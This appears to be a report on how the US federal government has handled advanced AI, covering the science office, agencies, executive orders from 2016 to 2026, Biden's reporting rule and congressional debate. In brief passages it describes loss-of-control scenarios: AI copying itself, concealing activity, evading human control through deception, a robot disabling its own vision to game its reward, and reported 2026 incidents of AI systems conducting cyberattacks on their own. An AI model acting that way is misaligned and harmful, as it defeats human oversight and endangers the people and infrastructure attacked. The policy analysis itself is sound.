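# The US federal government and advanced AI: how far it has engaged, why it came late, and what fuller engagement would look like

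## The offices, powers and terms involved

US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the statutes, presidential orders, budgets and agency programs through which the national government promotes, buys, studies and restrains AI. No single agency runs it. Some of the policy deals with AI already in wide use and with harms such as fraud, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), discrimination in hiring or lending, and harm to children. Another part deals with the most capable systems and what might go wrong as companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build better ones. Critics hold that the federal government was late to address those risks and has done little about them, while others think it was right to hold back.

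### The terms

In this report, advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the more capable ones their developers are trying to build. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. The basic federal definition of AI is much broader. According to Business Today's summary in *'AI is like fake news'*, the US Code counts any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, which includes a bank's credit-scoring program as well as a frontier model.

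Since late September 2026 the executive branch has called all AI "Super Intelligence", which can mislead readers. The new term covers exactly the same systems as the old one, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Developers mostly use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

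A near-term issue is a harm from AI already in wide use. A long-horizon risk is large-scale harm that people expect mainly from more capable systems. Two examples are help with building a biological or nuclear weapon, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Loss of control could happen without malice if a system had a badly specified goal and enough skill to copy itself to other computers or conceal its activity. Much of the worry centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors, possibly faster than people can check it. Giella quotes a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of such a process if it ran entirely without constraints.

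There is no sharp line between near-term and long-term AI issues. Criminals already use AI to write phishing messages and malicious code, which makes AI-aided cyberattack a near-term issue. But the possible damage grows with the model's skill, and a skilled enough model could help attack a region's power supply rather than one hospital's billing system. The same skill would help a system that had escaped its operators evade them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, could fall under either heading. It is largely about cybersecurity, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* justifies it by citing the new national security considerations that advanced AI brings.

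Job loss is similar. A translator who loses work to a chatbot has a grievance today, and fear for jobs is already part of a nationwide backlash against AI, according to the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. If AI did most paid work, the effects would be much larger, extending beyond wages to tax revenue and political power, but that would require more capable systems than today's. A federal retraining program might be a response to either. Any count of federal action on long-horizon risk therefore depends partly on how one classifies cases like these.

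### What engagement means, and what a government can lag behind

"Engagement" must also be split into five things that can be observed separately before it can be measured. Attention is whether officials take up a subject in hearings, speeches and strategy documents. Knowledge is whether anyone in government can find out what a given model can do, which requires government tests or access to the developer's. Capacity is money and staff. Legal authority is the power to require someone outside the government to do something or stop. Action is what officials have done.

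Attention, expertise and authority don't always occur together. A Senate committee can hold a dozen hearings on loss of control and never report a bill. A testing center can learn a great deal about a model and have no power to delay its release. An enforcement agency with strong powers may have nobody on staff who understands the systems. The claim that Washington is ignoring advanced AI could therefore be false if it refers to attention and true if it refers to authority.

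Calling the government late also requires a point of comparison, and there are at least four. The most obvious is the technology itself, since models improve within months while a statute can take years. By this measure almost every government lags almost every new technology, so the gap matters only if harm can occur before the government catches up.

The government's own record on near-term issues is a tougher standard, because the institutions are the same. If Congress can pass a law on deepfakes, general gridlock doesn't fully explain why it has passed none on loss of control. The comparison is still a little unfair, because deepfakes already have victims who can testify, while loss of control is mostly a future risk.

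US engagement can also be judged against what other governments have done. In 2023 Britain set up a state institute to test frontier models, and in 2024 the European Union adopted a general AI law. Trailing them is a fault only if they chose well, which defenders of American restraint dispute.

Finally, a government can lag behind expert advice. This standard is hard to apply because experts disagree, and it doesn't distinguish officials who weighed a warning and declined to act from officials who never heard it.

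### The Office of Science and Technology Policy

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates federal agencies' research. Part of its job is to notice developments early, so it is a sensible place to look for early notice of advanced AI. Before 1976, presidents got scientific advice from boards that their successors often disbanded, and President Nixon abolished the last of these. Congress responded by establishing OSTP in law, as the Congressional Research Service (2023) recounts in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*.

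In that law, the *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976*, Congress told the office's director to gather information on significant trends in science and technology, "both current and prospective", and to assess whether they were likely to affect national goals. Congress also made it a principle of federal science policy that "the Government should act to minimize foreseeable injurious consequences" of technology. Anticipating such harm has therefore been official policy for fifty years, whether or not presidents have acted on it.

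The office has no power over anyone outside it. The director's main statutory functions are to advise the president, evaluate the federal research effort, help with research budgets and assist in coordinating research programs. None of these allows OSTP to write a rule for a company, inspect a model or impose a fine. It can publish principles, as it did in October 2022 with the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, but it can't require agencies or companies to adopt them.

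OSTP has limited influence on budgets. Each year OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, send agencies a joint memorandum on research priorities. OSTP then advises while agencies prepare their proposals and negotiate them with OMB. It does not review the proposals before they reach OMB, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the president, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices.

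The director often holds a second post, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology. The Senate confirms the director, but the president alone chooses the assistant, who may have closer access to the president and can give advice in confidence. Directors under George H. W. Bush, Clinton, Obama and Biden held both posts, but those under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term did not. Michael Kratsios, whom the Senate confirmed as director in March 2025, holds both, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for a July 2026 hearing at which he was the only listed witness. The double role complicates oversight because administrations have claimed that Congress cannot compel close presidential advisers to testify. Several committees, and the only court to rule directly on that claim, have rejected it.

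Two councils extend the office's reach. President Clinton created the National Science and Technology Council in 1993 to coordinate science policy across the government. The president formally chairs it and Cabinet secretaries attend, but it rarely meets at that level. OSTP staff do the work with lower-ranking agency officials in committees and working groups. The council has no appropriation, so agencies contributed about $12 million in fiscal 2010 and $18 million in fiscal 2018. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, created in 1990, brings in experts from outside government. An older Congressional Research Service report, *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, reports complaints from some experts that the first council has too little authority over agencies and the second too little influence on policy.

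OSTP is also small. Congress gave it $7.965 million for fiscal 2023, and the administration has requested the same amount for 2027, unchanged from 2025 and 2026. In constant 2021 dollars, its budget between fiscal 1993 and 2023 was highest in 1993, at $10.6 million, and lowest in 2021, at $5.0 million. Part of the decline is an accounting change, because the Energy Department took over the cost of the outside advisers' council in 2012.

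The office's own payroll covered the equivalent of 36 full-time staff at its peak in the mid-1990s and 19 in 2018. The budget chapter *Executive Office of the President* (White House, 2026) lists 24 for 2025 and an estimated 33 for 2026.

Those numbers understate the workforce, because OSTP also borrows people from other agencies and universities and takes in fellows who are often paid by outside foundations. In February 2020 it had 25 political and career staff and 34 officials on loan. The official estimate for fiscal 2023 was the equivalent of 46 full-time staff, but a staff list from October 2022, the first month of that fiscal year, has 136 names. Even 136 is modest for an office that covers climate, health, energy and national security. Under Biden, one of its six teams was mainly responsible for AI policy.

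Although the office lacks power, a president could make its director a good deal stronger without a new law, but only by delegating powers the president already has. A president may delegate presidential authority to an official whom the Senate has confirmed, and Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight of the National Cyber Director* lists the OSTP director among the few White House advisers who qualify.

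### The other offices

Responsibility for AI is spread over many other bodies, and which of them ought to lead is a matter of dispute.

The National Security Council brings together the president's senior foreign policy, defense and intelligence officials and coordinates policy among their departments. In a January 2025 order, Trump put the national security adviser, who runs the council's staff, and two other officials in charge of drafting an AI action plan. CounselStack reproduces the order in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

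The National Cyber Director, a post Congress created in the defense authorization act for 2021, advises the president on cybersecurity and related technologies. The director can review other agencies' cyber budgets but, according to Lawfare, cannot force an agency to change its budget. The office's budget was $22 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times OSTP's, and the administration has requested $17 million for 2027.

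The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and houses the unit that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology develops measurements and technical standards and does not police companies. Congress gave the institute $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. The administration wants $854 million for 2027. About two-thirds of the drop comes from one-time projects that Congress added.

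The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. This work gives it unusual expertise for judging how useful a model would be to an attacker.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks. It also helps defend privately owned infrastructure, such as power and water systems, mostly by giving advice. Trump's June 2026 order gave the Homeland Security secretary a role in strengthening federal cyber defenses, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

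The Energy Department owns the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and some of the world's fastest computers. Under the Genesis Mission of November 2025, the energy secretary is to combine the laboratories' data, computing and expertise to speed up research (ExecutiveGov, *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*).

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can pursue an AI company that misleads its customers without needing a new AI law. This makes it more useful against near-term issues than against loss of control over AI systems.

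Several congressional committees share responsibility for AI. The House Science Committee oversees OSTP and the standards institute, the Senate Commerce Committee has broad jurisdiction over technology companies, and the appropriations committees decide how much money the agencies get.

### The tools, from weakest to strongest

A president's usual instrument is the executive order, an instruction to federal agencies. It can take effect the same day, but a later president can revoke it just as fast, as Trump did in January 2025 with Biden's main order on AI. An order also cannot create powers that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted, which is why the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. A statute takes longer to make, but it can bind private companies directly and stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down.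 A president generally cannot use an order alone to preempt state law, which means displacing it with federal law.

Convening is the mildest tool. A president can invite people to the White House at any time, but those who attend don't have to do anything afterward. In September 2026, for example, Trump had nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch to discuss AI risks.

Funding can build knowledge and capacity inside the government or pay for safety research outside it. The president can propose a budget and steer money where Congress has left agencies some discretion, but he cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

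A voluntary agreement is a promise that companies make without being legally required to, and a president can seek one alone. In the June 2026 order, Trump encouraged developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to their models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). This access allows pre-deployment testing, which examines a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. A developer that refuses breaks no law, but one that wants federal contracts has a reason to cooperate.

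Procurement, the government's own buying, is firmer. A president can set conditions on it by order, within the purchasing laws Congress has passed. In July 2025 Trump told agency heads to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Such conditions apply only to companies that want to sell to the government. They may influence a company that depends on those sales more than a reporting rule would, so the ranking by force is rough.

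Required reporting means that a company must tell the government about, for example, a large training run, a test result or an accident. The government needs a statute to require this, but an existing one is sometimes enough. In 2023 President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to demand information from developers of the largest models. Critics doubted that the act authorized this.

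Licensing goes further because it makes an activity illegal until the government approves it. Federal regulators license nuclear reactors, for example. The Commerce Department already requires licenses to export certain advanced AI chips under a 2018 law, but that law is about exports, and Congress would have to give the department the power to license the training of models within the United States.

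Prohibition is the strongest tool. Congress used it in 2025 when it made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent. A president who wanted to forbid training models above some level of capability would also need a statute, unless the courts accepted an ambitious reading of existing emergency powers.

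## What official documents said about long-term AI risk, 2016 to early 2026

White House documents have discussed long-term AI risk in some years and omitted it in others. In 2016 the Obama White House described the possibility of machines escaping human control but concluded that it should have little effect on policy. Trump's 2019 order on AI did not mention the risk, and neither did Biden's science office in 2022. In 2023 Biden ordered companies to give the government the results of any tests of whether their models could copy themselves. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but his July 2025 plan for winning the AI race included some of the same concerns.

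### The 2016 report and the research plan

In mid-2016, OSTP co-hosted five public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and received 161 responses to a request for information. In October the White House published the results in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

Most of the report concerned AI already in use or close to it, such as self-driving cars, drones, hiring software and the risk scores some judges used in bail hearings. About a page covered what the council called general AI, a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The council described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems until machines are far ahead of people. In the dystopian version, humans end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct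 at worst".

The council doubted that this scenario would happen. It noted that the idea had long been a subject of science fiction, and suggested in a footnote that machine intelligence might keep increasing gradually even after passing the human level. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy", although it thought it prudent to pay them some attention. By 2016, then, the White House had heard the warnings and explained why it gave them little weight in policy.

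Some of the people most worried about advanced AI still welcomed the report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies how to keep such systems under control, had sent OSTP a submission. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI called the report "very promising" because OSTP had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. The council had noted that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison. He suspected that OSTP's staff knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

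The same council published a research plan alongside the report, and there it took the long-term problem more seriously. In the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), one of seven strategies was to make AI systems safe and secure. It included a paragraph on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", meaning the problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually want. The council wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of recursive self-improvement by rewriting their own software, and it called for four kinds of research:

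- systems that monitor themselves for departures from their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- ways for a system to infer its users' values and intentions
- sets of values that a self-modifying system provably could not change

This is a recognizable agenda for preventing loss of control, written six years before ChatGPT, but it came with no funding or deadline. The council put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 but did not specify a share for safety. Its two formal recommendations were a framework to coordinate research and a study of the research workforce.

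The two documents are consistent, since the main report also favored long-term research. Together they treated loss of control as a question for scientists rather than regulators.

### Would the right policies have been the same either way?

The council did not claim to know that the fears were wrong. It claimed that, in the near to medium term, the government should do almost exactly the same things whether they were right or wrong. Set out in steps, the argument is:

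1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. Tackling the security, privacy and safety problems of current AI is the best way to build the capacity to handle more speculative dangers later.
3. Research on longer-term capabilities, and on how to manage them, is worth funding in either case.
4. No other precaution is both urgent and worthwhile only if the fears are right.
5. Therefore the government can choose its current policies without deciding how likely the fears are.

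The fourth step is not in the report, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

If the best policies are the same whether or not the fears are right, nobody needs to know which is true before choosing. But the council said only that they were "almost" the same, and the few precautions that differ can matter a great deal when the possible loss is large. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worthwhile when the probability of that loss exceeds C divided by L. For example, a precaution that costs $1 billion and would prevent $200 billion of harm if the fears are right is worth buying if the chance that they are right exceeds 1 in 200. The council gave neither a probability nor a list of the precautions it was leaving out.

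Its forecast was also less well supported than it sounded. The council described "at least decades" as the consensus of private-sector experts. But it also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave human-level general AI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, which was 24 years away. One footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries. Another cited a review of past technology forecasts, which found that predictions more than ten years ahead rarely did better than a coin flip. The council used AI's history of failed predictions to caution against optimism about progress, but that history is an equally good reason to doubt confident predictions of slow progress. The cover letter called broadly human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. That period ends in 2036, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

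The council did have a plan for noticing if it was wrong. It asked researchers what would signal that general AI was approaching, and they gave three kinds of answer. The first was a single system that could do a wide range of loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. The second was a single method that could replace several specialized ones. The third was a solution to specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with others. The council gave the example of a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn much faster to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

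By 2023 large language models had made considerable progress toward the second and third of these, though no robot could clean a house as well as a person. The council had told an interagency subcommittee to watch for milestones and report regularly to senior officials, but had not said what those officials should do when a milestone was reached.

The claim that work on current problems carries over to later ones is partly right. The council relied on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 technical paper whose running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. A badly chosen reward might lead a much more capable system to a similar failure with worse results, so a solution for the robot could help there too. But checking a bail-risk score for racial bias teaches an agency little about whether a model could help someone make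 a pathogen. In the chapter on fairness and safety, the council advised federal agencies on decisions affecting individuals and left safety engineering to professional societies.

The unstated fourth step is the weakest. It takes time to establish a legal power to see developers' tests for dangerous capabilities, and to build secure laboratories that can repeat those tests. Much of that effort would be wasted if the fears proved wrong. Biden ordered work on both in 2023, which suggests that the two lists of policies were less alike than the council had thought.

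In the council's defense, such a reporting rule would have had no suitable models to cover in 2016. Officials writing one that year might have aimed it at game-playing programs or robots and missed language models. That is a good reason not to have regulated developers in 2016, but a poor one for delaying expertise inside the government, which takes years to build and which the council's own reasoning supported.

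### Other priorities, 2019 to 2022

Trump's February 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI was about competition. Its first directive was for agencies to prioritize AI research in their annual budgets, according to the updated *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019). Trump also told agencies to share more data with researchers, help develop technical standards and train workers. The order discusses privacy, civil liberties and public trust in broad terms, but does not mention general AI, loss of control or AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

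The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence came closer to addressing long-term AI risk in its final report of March 2021. Congress had created the commission as an independent advisory body, so its report did not bind the executive branch. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commissioners were mainly concerned with China, and they proposed large increases in research spending and a new White House council on technology competition. They also warned that AI could help design more dangerous pathogens, and they urged the government to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. They advised the government to monitor progress toward more general AI and make sure that such systems stayed aligned with human goals. The National Science and Technology Council had given similar advice in 2016, and neither body specified what developments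 should prompt the government to act.

OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights appeared in October 2022, about eight weeks before ChatGPT. Its five principles covered safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Its examples were systems that affect people's jobs, housing, medical care and encounters with the police. The Blueprint, OSTP's best-known AI document, addressed only near-term issues and did not cover general AI or catastrophic misuse, although OSTP had organized a workshop on AI safety and control six years earlier.

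### Commitments and orders in 2023 and 2024

The White House changed course within a year. In July 2023 Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have new models tested before release, partly by outsiders, and to guard model weights, the numerical values produced by training, which a thief would need to copy a model. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattack, and whether a model could copy itself. The companies also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and to study bias and privacy.

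Biden added legal force in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Loss of control had previously been an item on the research agenda. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

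Biden's order based its reporting requirements on computing power. It covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialized model might still help someone design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if their machines could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the general threshold in just under 12 days, though real training runs take longer because no cluster works at its theoretical maximum.

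No publicly known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that. The thresholds were also provisional, as Biden told the commerce secretary to replace them with better technical conditions and keep those up to date.

The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure before anyone knows what the model can do, so it is a useful early signal, but it measures danger only indirectly. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have to report it, while the developer of a dangerous model trained more efficiently might not. In 2024, the Commerce Department asked for comments on a proposed reporting rule. Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds on similar grounds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data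 Innovation, a think tank.

Biden required the reports under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about the industries that national defense depends on. Companies had to report their current and planned training runs, who possessed the model weights, and how the weights were protected. They also had to supply results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the government issued testing guidance, these results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Biden used a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cover foreign customers training large models on American cloud services.

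Biden told the Energy Department to develop tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, and required that the tools be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do. This meant preparing tests before the models arrived, whereas the 2016 council had asked officials to watch for milestones.

Most of the order's eight principles still concerned near-term issues, including competition, workers' rights, discrimination, consumer protection and privacy. Biden cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a foundation for the civil rights work. The order also addressed long-term risk, so near-term issues had not crowded it out in this case.

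Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 went further on frontier models. He made the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, the main contact for developers in government testing, which remained voluntary. The institute was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release. He asked it to examine risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and also whether models could behave maliciously on their own or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The last of these is close to recursive self-improvement, which the council had described eight years earlier as a distant possibility.

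### Revocation and the plans that followed

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he made it national policy to sustain American "global AI dominance", called for AI free of ideological bias, and told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order. He did not mention loss of control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, certain tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in Biden's.

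Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still discussed the risks of advanced AI. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced systems hard to predict and risky to use in defense. But the plan was largely about removing regulations, building data centers and exporting American technology. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* highlights its call to meet world demand for AI through exports.

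America's AI Action Plan recommended a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, on three problems: working out what is happening inside a model (interpretability), keeping a system within limits even if it is unreliable (control), and making models harder to trick (robustness). It also called for more federal work on evaluating AI systems, and for the Commerce Department's testing unit to examine frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

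The plan does not describe a system escaping human control, and it justifies control research mainly on grounds of reliability and defense. Even so, the research it recommends is much the same as what someone worried about loss of control would want. The plan does not, however, require developers to do anything before releasing a model.

On near-term issues, America's AI Action Plan called for better ways for courts to handle deepfake evidence and more retraining for workers. It also called for removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risk. Under Trump, federal priorities therefore changed at least as sharply on discrimination as on dangerous capabilities.

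In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his administration considered burdensome. He also asked advisers to draft national legislation that would leave state child-safety laws alone. The order does not mention loss of control or catastrophic misuse, but it could still affect how states regulate both, because the laws at risk included California's 2025 statute on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

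The legislative framework that followed in March 2026 was a set of recommendations to Congress. It included specific proposals on children, creators' rights, free speech, electricity costs and job training, along with a national standard that would displace many state laws. The White House advised Congress not to create a new AI regulator. On long-term risk, it asked only that security agencies have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, and it proposed no binding requirements for developers.

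### The documents side by side

| Document | General AI or loss of control | Catastrophic misuse | What it ordered or advised | Near-term issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 report, National Science and Technology Council | Names both; advises little effect on policy | Discusses cyberattack and autonomous weapons | Monitor milestones; fund basic research | Bias, transport safety, jobs |
| 2016 research plan, National Science and Technology Council | Recursive self-improvement and confinement | Attacks on AI systems | Research priorities, without funding | Fairness, privacy, transparency |
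| 2019 order on AI leadership | No | No | Prioritize AI research in budgets | Privacy, civil liberties, training |
| 2021 security commission (independent) | Advises monitoring more general AI | Pathogens and cyberattack | Advice only | Civil rights, privacy, disinformation |
| 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | No | No | Five non-binding principles | Its whole subject |
| July 2023 commitments | Self-replication | Weapons and cyberattack | Voluntary testing and security | Marking AI content, bias, privacy |
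| 2023 Order 14110, Federal Register | Evasion of human control; self-replication | Weapons and cyberattack | Mandatory reports above 10²⁶ operations | Fraud, discrimination, work, privacy |
| October 2024 memorandum | Autonomous malicious behavior; automated AI development | Weapons and cyberattack | Seek voluntary tests of at least two models | Rights in national security uses |
| January 2025 orders | No | No | Revoke Order 14110; write a new plan | Ideological bias |
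| July 2025 Action Plan | Control research, without the scenario | Weapons and cyberattack | Research and evaluation | Deepfake evidence, retraining |
| December 2025 order | No | No | Challenge state laws; draft legislation | Spares state child-safety laws |
| March 2026 framework | No | General reference to security dangers | Advice to Congress | Children, creators, speech, energy costs |

Official attention to long-term AI risk has been uneven. Officials discussed loss of control in 2016, dropped the subject for several years, wrote it into an order in 2023 and then stopped using the term. Concern about catastrophic misuse has better survived the change of party, perhaps because stopping a terrorist with a pathogen is closer to security agencies' existing work than keeping control of an AI system.

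### What happened to the 2023 reporting rule

An official document is much better evidence of what an administration wanted people to think it cared about than of what agencies did. A small example is the draft rule on chip exports that the Commerce Department submitted for review by other agencies in late February 2026, under the heading "AI Action Plan Implementation". Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the entry then disappeared from the government's tracking system without explanation, and that an official told Reuters the proposal had never got beyond an early draft.

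The reporting requirement in Order 14110 matters more because it was the firmest demand any of these documents placed on developers. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

Biden had asked for information on an ongoing basis, but a survey collects it only once. The bureau's proposal for regular reports appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, more than ten months after the order. Companies above the technical thresholds would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to keep reporting until it confirmed seven times in a row that nothing had changed.

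The bureau also had to justify the rule under a law about defense production. It argued that military suppliers would build dual-use models into equipment, intelligence devices and security software, so the government needed to know how many companies were making such models and how reliable the models were. It also argued that adversaries might use them to develop weapons, so officials needed the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, including self-replication. The second argument stretches the law further than the first, because its main concern is harm to the public, whether or not a defense contractor buys the model.

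Comments closed on October 11, 2024. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the underlying order on January 20, 2025, so the quarterly system never started. In practice, frontier developers had to answer one survey, although the text of Order 14110 suggests that they had to report regularly on their models from early 2024. The bureau treats answers collected under this authority as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the government learned from them.

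## What Congress has debated and enacted

Biden's officials based their reporting rule for frontier developers on a Korean War law because Congress had passed no newer law they could use. Since 2023 members of Congress have discussed the risks of advanced AI fairly often but have enacted almost no legislation on them. Their record on near-term issues is better, though by less than one might expect. The gap between the two varies depending on whether one compares members' statements, hearings or enacted laws.

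### What members say

In one informal survey, a researcher spent a few hundred dollars having Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, search the web for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried that AI might endanger humanity, and how far they saw AI as a race with China. The researcher compared these scores with ratings of each member's ideology.

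The researcher judged that about 20 members of Congress took general AI seriously. Claude found no substantial statement about AI of any kind from 151 others, more than a quarter of Congress.

The published list names 21 members of Congress: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent. But the researcher thought seven of them, six of whom are Republicans, cared mainly about beating China. That leaves at most 14 members, under 3 percent of Congress, who had spoken of general AI as a danger in itself. Interest in general AI was split about evenly between the parties, but the members who feared it were mostly Democrats.

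A few of the most worried members have technical training. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, and Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes Beyer's argument that Congress can't ignore warnings of human extinction even if the chance is one in a thousand. The National Science and Technology Council did not make this kind of calculation in 2016.

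The scoring was loose. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri is on the list, but his sample quotation only calls AI one of the most consequential technologies of the century, which doesn't show that he is familiar with general AI. Dan Crenshaw of Texas is there because of a podcast he recorded in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that AI will cause human extinction. The researcher checked the published quotations and a sample of the scores but did not report comparing the scores with other people's ratings. Claude could also find only what members had said in public, so it may have missed members who have firm views but no statements online.

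The survey also predates the mid-2026 incidents in which AI systems carried out cyberattacks on their own. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that by September three senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill, and Sanders was arranging a closed briefing for colleagues on AI's "extraordinary dangers". So the figure of 20 is probably too low now. It is a rough estimate for the period before the incidents, but scoring errors could not explain the gap between 20 members and 535.

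Many members also raise near-term and long-term problems together, so sorting them into two camps can mislead. At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on AI in April 2026, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, one member worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another asked about AI-made pornography of real people. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, then asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but added that the government should seriously fund safety research.

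### The Senate in 2023 and 2024

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee. Twenty-one witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony.

| Hearing | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) |
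| Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| The Future of Journalism | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
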